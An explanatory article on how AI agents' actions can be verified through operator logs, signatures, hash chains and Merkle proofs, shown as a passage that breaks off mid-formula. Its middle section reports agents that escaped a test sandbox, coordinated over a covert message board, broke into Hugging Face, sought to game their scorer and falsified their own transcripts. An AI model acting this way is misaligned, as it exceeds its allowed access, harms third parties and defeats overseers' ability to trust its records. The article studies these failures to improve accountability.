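# Verifying what an AI agent did: operator logs, validator networks, trusted hardware, multi-party computation and cryptographic receipts

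## What it means to verify an agent's actions

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that calls tools and services to carry out actions such as paying an invoice, sending an email or deleting a file. Verifying an agent's actions means establishing what it did from evidence that does not rest solely on its operator's word. Most methods do this after the fact, though some check an action before it takes effect. They include ordinary logs, signed receipts, networks of validators that vote on a claim, processors that attest to the program they run, and mathematical proofs that a computation followed a rule.

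The need to verify agents' actions grows as organisations delegate more work to them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that companies in finance, health care and IT already run agents that chain calls to outside services and act across company boundaries, mostly without a person watching. It cites a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which organisations expressed 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents but on average actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. Gravitee sells agent management software, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

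### An invoice agent and the parties around it

Suppose a firm outsources its invoice payments to a company that runs an AI agent on its own machines. The firm's rules are that the agent may pay only approved suppliers and no more than $5,000 per invoice. One day the agent makes 40 tool calls, which are requests to other programs or services. Twelve are payments, and the other 28 are for tasks such as opening invoices and looking up suppliers. Payment 7, for $4,800, goes to an account that is not on the firm's list. A check of amounts alone would miss this because the payment is under the limit.

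The outside company is the operator, which runs the agent and controls the machines. The firm is the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts. The bank is the receiver, which gets the payment call and carries it out. The verifier is whoever checks what happened, who might be the firm's own accountant, an auditor or a court.

It helps to distinguish the action, the record and the judgement. The action is the transfer of $4,800 out of the firm's account. The record is what a person or program wrote down about it, such as a log line with a time, an amount and an account number. The judgement is the finding that the payment broke a rule. Each can go wrong on its own. Money can move without being logged, a log line can describe a transfer that the bank refused, and an accurate record can describe a payment that nobody should have made.

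Judging the payment also requires the list of approved suppliers as it stood that day, which the payment record does not contain. If the operator also keeps that list and adds the stranger's account to it in the evening, payment 7 will look proper even though nobody has changed its record. A verifier therefore needs evidence of what the rule was at the time of the payment, as well as of what the agent did.

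Responsibility also has two parts. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes an identity scheme for agents in China, treats accountability as tracing an action to the agent that performed it, and then tracing that agent to its principal. A log could prove that one of the operator's agents sent the $4,800 without showing whether that agent was working for this firm or another client.

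### Hashes and signatures

Most ways of protecting a record use two cryptographic tools. The first, a cryptographic hash function, turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. SHA-256, a very common hash function, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest. Changing a single character gives a digest with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a digest. If the firm holds the digest of the record of payment 7 and the operator later changes the account number, the new record will not match that digest. The digest doesn't protect the record if the operator stores the only copy next to it, because the operator can then replace both.

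A digital signature ties a record to the holder of a key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, each signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. To sign a record of payment 7, the bank computes the record's digest, runs a signing algorithm on the digest with its private key, and hands over the record and the signature. The verifier recomputes the digest from the record and uses the bank's public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if even one character of the record has changed or if a different key produced the signature.

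According to NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Because any third party can repeat the check, the signer cannot easily deny the signature later, a property cryptographers call non-repudiation. These assurances depend on the private key staying secret, because a thief who has the bank's key can sign as the bank.

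So it matters who holds the key. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol that lets agents of different organisations work together, a core program called the kernel holds the agent's private key and does all the signing, so the rest of the agent's software never touches the key. The paper concludes that a valid signature on a log entry proves that the named agent performed the action, and that the agent could deny it only by claiming that someone had compromised the kernel. This is a fair argument against a misbehaving agent, but it is weaker against a misbehaving operator, who in the invoice case owns the machine on which the kernel would run. Unless something else protects the kernel, the firm is still relying on the operator.

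A signature does not show that the signed statement is true. The operator could falsely state that payment 7 went to an approved supplier and sign the statement, and the signature would still pass every check. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), W3C's web standard for signed credentials, warns that a credential can be verifiable without its claims being true. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), an internet standard for public registers of signed statements, likewise notes that issuers can make false statements on purpose or by mistake, and that registering a statement proves only who produced it. The date in a signed record is also only the signer's claim.

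A signature also doesn't show that anyone intended the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes key-holder non-repudiation from intent non-repudiation. The first proves that the holder of a key made a signature, and it works reliably. The second would prove that a human understood and intended the specific effect. The firm approved the task of paying invoices, but the model's probabilistic reasoning turned that task into a transfer to one particular account, and this step leaves no cryptographic trace. The paper argues that more cryptography cannot close the gap. Either a person has to approve the actions that matter, or a formal method has to show that the action falls within the original instruction. The firm's two rules are simple enough for a program to test on every payment, but a rule such as "pay only for goods that we actually received" is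 not.

### Who could lie without being found out

A trust model lists which parties must be honest, and which components must work as designed, for a check to be credible. The practical way to find it is to ask of each party whether it could lie without anyone finding out. *do trust models deserve their title*, an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin reposted on HackerNoon, defines trust as the use of any assumptions about how other people behave. Its first question about any system is how many people have to behave as expected.

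The operator alone can corrupt an ordinary agent log, because either the agent's own software or the operator's writes it. The log can also be unreliable without any dishonesty. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out that when an agent goes wrong through a bug or an attack, the same code path that misbehaves also writes the trace.

The answer also depends on which fact is in dispute. The firm's bank statement, which the operator doesn't control, shows the $4,800 payment and the account that received it, so the operator could not lie about either for long. But the statement doesn't show which invoice the agent was reading, or whether one of the operator's employees typed in the account number by hand. For those facts, the firm has only the operator's word. Many other actions, such as deleting a file on the operator's own machines, leave no independent record like a bank statement.

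In Figuera's own proposal, the receiver signs a receipt for each call. The trust model is unusually explicit. The attacker may control the agent, the operator's machines and the network path, but does not hold the receivers' signing keys or the key the principal uses to decrypt the receipts. The model also assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest. For payment 7, this last assumption is stronger than it seems, because only the bank sees the transfer and so the bank has to be the honest service.

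### Six tests

A verification method can protect the record of payment 7 against some failures but not others. Six failures matter most, and any method can be tested against each of them.

- Later alteration. The record was accurate when the recorder wrote it, and somebody changed it afterwards, for example by swapping in the account number of an approved supplier.
- Missing record. The log has 11 payments, or it has 12 and the verifier sees only 11. The property that rules this out is completeness: every action of the kind in question has a record, and the verifier gets all of them. Signatures do not supply it. Birkholz and colleagues note that issuers can submit some of their statements to a register and hold back others, and the signatures on those they do submit remain perfectly valid.
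- False capture. The record was untrue from the start. The log line gave an approved supplier's account while the money went elsewhere. Since nobody changed anything later, a search for alterations finds nothing.
- Split view. The operator shows the firm a log in which payment 7 went to an approved supplier, and shows an auditor a log with the real account number. Each copy is consistent in itself, and only a comparison would expose the difference. In the vocabulary of Birkholz and colleagues this is equivocation, when the keeper of a register gives conflicting proofs to different readers.
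- Substitution. The operator promised a certain model with certain instructions and ran something else, perhaps a cheaper model. A model card, the developer's published description of a model, is no help here, because it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one on the card. Otsuka and colleagues find a wider gap: existing credentials authenticate the container, such as a token or a running process, and not the model weights or the instructions inside it.
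- Faithful record of a wrong act. Everything in the record is true and the payment should still not have happened. A fraudster sends a forged invoice in the name of an approved supplier, with new bank details, and the agent pays it. Otsuka and colleagues describe a harsher variant, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The agent's token is correctly signed and its model hash matches, yet the agent is now following the attacker's instructions.

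Payment 7 is itself wrong, whatever its cause. The other five tests concern whether the firm can find out about it and whom it can hold accountable.

### A formal definition: agent non-repudiation

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) give a definition precise enough to compare with these tests. They are mainly concerned with fabricated research. They want an independent service to sign a record of each experiment as it runs, using a key the researcher never holds, and they extend the idea to agents.

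The definition starts from a designation *D*, a rule that picks out the actions that somebody must account for, such as tool calls, file writes or messages. For the invoice agent, *D* might select the 12 payments or all 40 calls. A system provides agent non-repudiation with respect to *D* if, for every executed action *xₖ* that *D* selects, the record *L* contains an entry *eₖ* that binds together:

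- the identity *αₖ* of the agent that performed the action;
- the content (*ιₖ*, *ωₖ*), meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time;
- the position of the action in the order of the session.

After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, can deny or alter any of these without a verifier *V* rejecting the record and locating the altered entry. The entry for payment 7 would identify the agent, contain the request for $4,800 (including the account number) and the bank's reply, and show that the payment came between payments 6 and 8.

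Keita and Homan also require completeness "by construction", meaning that no path through the system may let a designated action take effect before its entry exists. Telling the agent to log its own actions does not meet this requirement, since a bug or a dishonest operator could let an action through without an entry. An entry written before a payment is sent cannot contain the bank's reply, so a recorder presumably has to write twice, once before the call and once after it.

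Later alteration is the test that the definition meets most squarely. For experiments, Keita and Homan also state a bound. Let *R* be the record that the observing program made of a run, and let an attacker with realistic computing power offer a record *R′* with a signature *σ′*. Then

Pr(Verify(*R′*, *σ′*) = 1 and *R′* ≠ *R*) ≤ *p* + *q*,

where *p* is the probability of forging a signature and *q* that of finding two inputs with the same digest, both practically zero. The inequality compares the attacker's record with *R*, the observer's record. Nothing in it ties *R* to what really happened.

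The guarantee therefore does not cover false capture. Keita and Homan acknowledge that an entry in their own software, K-Veritas, shows what the recorder logged at the time, and that a compromised operating system can feed false readings to a recorder running on top of it. This limitation is serious for the firm because the operator controls the operating system.

The definition addresses missing records only for actions covered by *D*. If *D* covers only payments and the agent emails the supplier list to a stranger, the email doesn't need an entry. Work that bypasses the recorder also goes undetected, as Keita and Homan concede for experiments that a researcher runs outside the observer.

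The definition doesn't mention split views, in which two readers get conflicting copies of a record, but it should still cover them because at least one copy must differ from the true record and fail the check. This works only as long as the signing service signs a single version of each session. A service colluding with the operator, or a thief with the service's key, could sign two versions, and both readers would see a valid signature.

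*αₖ* identifies the agent but need not contain anything about the model or instructions behind the name, so a cheaper model could be substituted under the same name and still leave a flawless record. The record also can't show whether an act was wrong. Keita and Homan accept the equivalent limit for science, where a poorly controlled experiment with verified numbers is still a poor experiment. A sound entry for payment 7 would stop the operator from later denying what it recorded about the transfer. The firm would still have to compare the account with its own list, and then work out whether the money went there because of a forged invoice, a faulty model or a dishonest employee.

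## Logs kept by the operator

To find out why payment 7 went to a stranger's account, the firm would probably start by asking the operator for the agent's log. Almost every agent produces one. Developers need it to find faults, and the software that runs the agent already handles everything the log records, so logging requires no special hardware or help from the bank. The log is also usually the only record of what the agent had read and what it wrote to itself before it paid.

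### What the log holds and who can write to it

Formats differ between products, but the log of a tool-using agent usually has these parts:

| Part of the log | Entry for payment 7 | Who else has this information |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The operator's instructions, the firm's two rules and the text of the invoice | The firm, for its own rules |
| Reasoning | The model's working text, such as why it took the account to be a supplier's | Usually nobody |
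| Tool call | The request to pay $4,800 into a certain account | The bank |
| Result | The bank's reply | The bank |
| Time | A reading of the operator's clock | The bank, for when the request arrived |

A model's reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is text it writes while working towards an answer. If the operator rents the model from an AI developer, the developer may also keep the prompts and reasoning for a while. Otherwise, the operator has the only copy.

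The harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, usually writes the entries. It sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns some reasoning and a request to pay $4,800. The harness passes the request to a tool, which calls the bank. When the bank replies, the harness adds the reply to the conversation, writes it to the log, and sends the conversation back to the model for the next step.

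The operator's administrators can normally change or delete any of these entries, and so can an intruder who obtains an administrator's password. Whether the agent can also do this depends on where the log is stored. Agents often work in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files, and an agent may be able to edit a log stored inside its own container. A log that the harness writes on another machine is much harder for the agent to reach. But the harness can only record the results it receives, so if a result is false, the log will contain that false result.

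The operator decides how long to keep the log, unless a contract or a law sets a minimum. Operators have ordinary reasons to delete logs early, since logs of long tasks take up a lot of space and contain a lot of clients' data. A firm that discovers payment 7 at its annual audit may find that the operator has already deleted the log.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is probably the best public test so far of how well such logs work as evidence. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. The agents were not supposed to have contact with the open internet or with one another. They reached the internet through a server that supplied them with software packages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems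 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system and said it did not know which model the system used. OpenAI says in its technical report that an alert on 19 July prompted its investigation, and that it linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, after the two companies compared information about stolen credentials. By then the evidence had existed on OpenAI's side for about a week.

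OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also claims that the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the agents' reasoning contained enough evidence to detect what they were doing, but OpenAI had no system for reading it.

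### What outsiders found in OpenAI's transcripts

OpenAI then let three outside researchers read its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

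The transcripts were especially useful for judging motive. Hugging Face, working from outside, concluded that the intruder wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use. But the reasoning is text written by a model, and it may not reflect what drove the behaviour. People can also interpret it differently. OpenAI had the same transcripts and describes the agents as looking for solutions, much as Hugging Face does.

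The review found that the agents had falsified at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, which contained entries where the recorded command or result differed from what had happened. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious tests, and no agent that had managed to rewrite its earlier entries. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their search missed at least one falsification they already knew about and a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot.

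The agents did this because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around half. Wijk and colleagues saw very little sign that the agents wanted to deceive human readers, which is somewhat reassuring. But many companies will want to check their agents' logs automatically, and an agent that expects this could have the same motive to falsify its log.

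This means that anyone relying on an operator's log has to trust the agent as well as the operator. OpenAI's transcripts would have been false in places even if OpenAI had been entirely honest, because the agents had a reason to falsify them and the skill to do it. An invoice agent is much less likely to falsify its log than a model that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability with the usual safeguards off. But an operator still has to justify the assumption that an agent cannot influence its own log.

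OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this finding. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, and they guess that a scoring model, if there had been one, would have read the same transcripts. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI had not observed these cases. Neither report resolves this. They were published on the same day, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

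### Missing transcripts

On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and put the coverage at roughly 30%, which means the transcripts left out most of the attack.

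For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. This time the transcripts were selected by a simple text search for any agent in the evaluation that had touched the main board between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues repeated the test, found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, and identified a likely author for six more. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost unintentionally, because OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's container to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript.

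The transcripts alone could not have revealed these gaps. The test worked because the board was a second record of the same events, though it also came from OpenAI. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted it, so they could probably edit or delete messages. The researchers think it unlikely that this materially changed the copy, but they can't rule it out. They also had little evidence from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a fresh package server. OpenAI says the switch wiped the messages on the earlier board, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before that date.

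### Missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. This is a serious gap for an attack by hundreds of agents, since the order of events shows which agents discovered a technique and which copied it.

Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated the times. They looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a freshly dated web page. These served as fixed points, and the researchers spread the messages between them evenly. If message *i* has the known time *tᵢ* and message *j* the known time *tⱼ*, the estimate for a message *k* between them is

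*tₖ* ≈ *tᵢ* + (*tⱼ* − *tᵢ*) × (*k* − *i*) / (*j* − *i*).

Suppose the invoice agent's log shows 10:00 at message 200 and 10:30 at message 260, and payment 7 is message 220. The payment is a third of the way between the two timestamped messages, so the estimate is 10:10. The formula assumes that every message took the same amount of time. If the agent waited 20 minutes for the bank at message 210, the estimate will be at least 10 minutes too early.

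The researchers tested the method by hiding one known time, predicting it from its neighbours and comparing the two. Over about 139,000 such trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered places where a neighbour was close by. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimated times among them were accurate to within a few minutes.

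The reconstruction seems good enough to establish the broad course of the attack, which unfolded over days, but it would not settle which of two events a minute apart came first. It also takes its fixed points from recorded tool results, entries of a kind that some agents had falsified, although the researchers discarded times that did not fit the rest of a transcript. An operator that wants its log to serve as evidence should record a time for every action from the start, which takes almost no extra effort.

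### An OpenAI model as the reader

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Three people could not read them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages by hand. The agents used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI.

The model made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A subtler problem was that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

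GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they say they cannot rule this out and are not confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer would have removed this doubt, though presumably not the ordinary errors. The headline figures, including the 96 falsified transcripts and the 700 attackers, come from this process and are best treated as careful estimates.

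### Hugging Face's own reconstruction

Hugging Face had meanwhile reconstructed the attack from its side, and it published a timeline in late July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from this timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters.

Most of this came from the agents' logs rather than Hugging Face's own monitoring. Before reaching Hugging Face, the agents had taken over a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that belonged to another company's customer, and used it as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while it was fighting off the intrusion. It then matched the actions in those logs with its own server records, and used an AI model to decipher most of the material the agents had encrypted.

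Hugging Face's server records are much better evidence of what happened on its machines than OpenAI's transcripts, because OpenAI could not have edited them. The sandbox logs are weaker evidence because the agents had full control of that machine and could in principle have changed the logs before anyone retrieved them. Hugging Face also recovered only part of these logs. It first reported having a full log of the attacker's actions, but the later timeline includes only the actions the company was able to recover.

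Hugging Face could not tell from its own evidence whose model it was dealing with, and it had to infer the motive. Its timeline describes the intruder as a single agent, while OpenAI's transcripts showed hundreds of agents that divided up the work on a message board inside OpenAI.

Hugging Face also used AI to analyse its evidence. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with OpenAI's filters until OpenAI turned them off. An investigator who depends on a hosted model needs its provider's cooperation, which is awkward when the provider is also under investigation.

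### Whether readers on the operator's terms are independent

METR and Redwood called their work an independent investigation. Critics can fairly object that OpenAI controlled most of the conditions. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreed scope was seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were. The researchers could request data but not fetch it themselves, and they could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents.

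OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the public report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with over 100 in the private version, and withheld details of how the research model was trained and used. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the researchers edited the report in response. METR depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

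Several facts count against this objection. METR took no payment apart from the free credits. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out the limits of their data, and the second extension raised the share of relevant activity the data covered from about 30% to over 90%. The researchers learned from this larger set about the falsified transcripts, which OpenAI had not published and which reflect badly on it. The report also states at the start that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, an assurance the researchers could have withheld if they had disagreed.

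The arrangement worked fairly well as a check on an operator's mistaken or self-serving reading of its own logs, since the researchers reached their own conclusions and published them. It does much less against an operator that hides or edits records. To judge whether the transcripts were complete and unedited, the researchers had OpenAI's word, the absence of visible redactions, and the comparison with the message board. OpenAI could have defeated that comparison by removing an agent's messages as well as its transcript, which would take more work but is possible for a company that holds both. There is no evidence that OpenAI hid or edited any records, but the firm in the invoice example needs a check that would still work if its operator did.

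A client of an ordinary operator is also unlikely to get access like this. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny after a break-in at another company, and assembling the data still took three visits. The client would have to specify in the contract, before anything goes wrong, which logs it may see, how soon it may see them, how long the operator must keep them, and which of them picks the sample.

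### What the EU AI Act requires

Some operators will soon have a legal duty to keep logs. The EU AI Act imposes one for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. Three provisions matter here:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Only for remote biometric identification does the article list minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use.
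- Article 19 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs that are under its control. The period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.
- Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

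None of these duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Omnibus became law on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The three articles don't require logs to be protected against alteration, and they don't mention signatures, copies held by an outside party, or any other means of showing that a log is unchanged. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but an operator that edits its own log is not an unauthorised third party. A plain text file that any administrator can rewrite would apparently satisfy Article 12. The Act's fines for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information may deter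 an operator from falsifying a log, but they don't help anyone detect the change.

Paying invoices is not among the high-risk uses, so the Act would probably not require the operator to keep a log of payment 7. Even where the duty applies, the required retention period of six months is shorter than the year between annual audits.

### Payment 7 in the operator's log

Even if the operator gives the firm everything it has on payment 7, the firm cannot tell from an ordinary log whether an administrator has edited a line, because an edited line looks like any other. Detecting such a change requires an added mechanism, such as a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it.

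The administrator can just as easily delete the entry. The bank statement would expose this deletion, but it would not help with most of the other 28 calls, because they never reach the bank.

False capture is possible because the operator can have its software write a false account number from the start, and an agent able to interfere with its own tools could do the same without the operator's knowledge. The operator can also create a split view by exporting a different version of the log for each reader. The log doesn't rule out substitution either, because the operator's software fills in any model name it contains.

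The log is most useful when it accurately records a wrong action. If a forged invoice misled the agent, the logged prompt will contain the invoice, and the reasoning may show that the agent noticed the new bank details and accepted them. From this information, which the bank doesn't have, the firm can learn what went wrong and which control to add. But if one of the operator's own employees had typed in the account number, the operator would have every reason to produce exactly the same log. To tell the two cases apart, the firm would need evidence from outside the operator, such as the original email on a mail server that the operator doesn't run.

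## Logs whose alteration can be detected

An administrator can edit an ordinary log without leaving a trace in it. In a hash chain, the digest of each record depends on every record before it, so anyone who kept an earlier digest can check whether somebody has since changed the records it covers. Engineers call such a log tamper-evident because it makes changes detectable, though it doesn't prevent them.

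### A hash chain of three payments

Suppose the operator's log has three records, for payments 6, 7 and 8. The logging program computes the digest of each record together with the digest of the record before it:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*),

where *rᵢ* is record *i*, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the program uses a string of zeros instead. The digests below are invented and only four characters long.

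| Record | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment 6, $1,200 to account 3310 | 0000 | 8c1f |
| 2 | Payment 7, $4,800 to account 9042 | 8c1f | 41d7 |
| 3 | Payment 8, $650 to account 2275 | 41d7 | e09b |

A verifier starts at record 1 and recomputes every digest. If an administrator has changed the account in record 2 to 5518, which belongs to an approved supplier, the verifier computes b672 for record 2 where the log has 41d7, and the check fails. If the administrator has also replaced 41d7 with b672 in record 2, the check fails at record 3 instead, because record 3 still gives 41d7 as the previous digest.

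A hash chain protects only the data that goes into the hashes. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a draft log format for agent sessions, hashes the record number, session, action type, tool, cost, time and previous digest, but not the tool call's inputs and outputs. An operator could therefore change the account number in a logged payment and the chain would still pass verification, although Stone writes that a change to any field is detectable.

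### Deleting a record and recomputing the chain

An operator that controls the whole file can delete a record and repair the chain. To remove payment 7, it deletes record 2, changes the previous digest in the record for payment 8 to 8c1f, and recomputes that record's own digest, say 5d3e. The result is a valid chain of two records with no trace of the deleted one. The operator can also update any record numbers and replace any signature it made on the final digest. Recomputing the digests of a million records takes an ordinary computer only seconds.

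The deletion can be detected if someone outside the operator's control already holds the earlier record count and final digest, here 3 and e09b. When the log has grown to 12 records, the firm recomputes the chain up to the third record and compares the result with e09b. The firm uses the count to know where to stop and to detect records cut off the end, since the shortened chain would still be valid. A mismatch proves that the two versions differ, but not why. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, notes that deleted records, two histories signed by the same party and a signer's mistake can all produce the same mismatch.

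A small open-source package called halo-record builds such a chain from an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals. Its developer, Brian Kuan, writes on the project's PyPI page, *halo-record*, that the chain will still pass its checks if an operator removes a day's records and recomputes the digests, or never records an action. He maintains, however, that a chain held by the operator alone does prove that nobody edited or reordered the records.

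This second claim is too strong, because an operator that can re-seal the chain after a deletion can do the same after an edit. Readers of the forum Hacker News raised this problem, and Kuan, posting as brian_kuan in *Show HN* (2026), agreed with one of them that the protection comes from publishing the state of the chain promptly.

Kuan's remedy is a witness, an outside party that regularly stores the count and the final digest. The witness never sees the records, so the firm's invoices stay private. But Help Net Security's August report, *Halo-record* (2026), points out that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to the operator's customers. Kuan hopes to fund the work by hosting a witness. In the July forum discussion, he agreed with a reader that no well-known organisation was hosting one yet.

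How often the witness stores a digest also matters. If it stores one at 10:00 and the next at 11:00, and the agent makes payment 7 at 10:10, the operator has 50 minutes to rewrite the record of that payment without being detected.

### Changing the key after every record

Some of the earlier work on secure logs was about a different attacker, an intruder who takes over the logging machine. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and stops this intruder from reading entries made before the break-in, or from changing or destroying them undetected. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes an email from Kelsey that outlines how the protection against changes works. The machine gives each record an authentication code, which is a kind of digest computed with a secret key. It then uses a one-way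 function to derive the next key from the current one, and it must erase the old key.

An intruder who breaks in after payment 7 finds only the current key. Since the function can't be run backwards, the intruder can't recover the key for payment 7 or produce a valid code for an altered record of that payment. A separate trusted machine that holds the first key can derive all the others and check every code.

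This defends well against an outsider but does little against the operator in the invoice example, who controlled the machine from the beginning and could have kept a copy of the first key.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A hash chain is also slow to check. To show that payment 7 belongs to a chain with a certain final digest, the operator has to supply data for every later record. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that proving one random event is in a log of 80 million could take 800 MB of data with a hash chain. The paper's own system needed 3 KB because it used a form of Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs instead of in a line.

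Take the first eight payments. The log hashes each record to get *L₁* to *L₈*, and then hashes neighbouring digests together until only one is left:

- *A* = H(*L₁*, *L₂*), *B* = H(*L₃*, *L₄*), *C* = H(*L₅*, *L₆*) and *D* = H(*L₇*, *L₈*);
- *E* = H(*A*, *B*) and *F* = H(*C*, *D*);
- *R* = H(*E*, *F*).

The last digest, *R*, is the root, and a change to any of the eight records changes it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) adds one byte before hashing, 0 for a record and 1 for a pair of digests, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a record.

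An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree with a given root. Suppose the firm has the root *R* and the record of payment 7. The operator sends three digests, *L₈*, *C* and *E*, and the firm does the following:

1. It hashes the record of payment 7 to get *L₇*.
2. It hashes *L₇* with *L₈* to get *D*.
3. It hashes *C* with *D* to get *F*.
4. It hashes *E* with *F* and compares the result with *R*.

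If the results match, the record is in the tree. To make an altered record pass, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same digest, which is not practically possible. The firm also doesn't have to see the other seven records, which is useful if they belong to other clients.

An inclusion proof needs one digest for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Speed isn't much of an obstacle either, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core and the invoice agent makes 40 calls a day.

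### Consistency proofs

An inclusion proof applies to one root, and the root changes whenever the log grows. The operator must therefore also provide a consistency proof, which shows that the new log still contains everything in the old one.

Suppose the firm stored the root when the log had seven records. At that point *L₇* had no partner, so the log hashed it directly with *C*, and the old root was

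*R₇* = H(*E*, H(*C*, *L₇*)).

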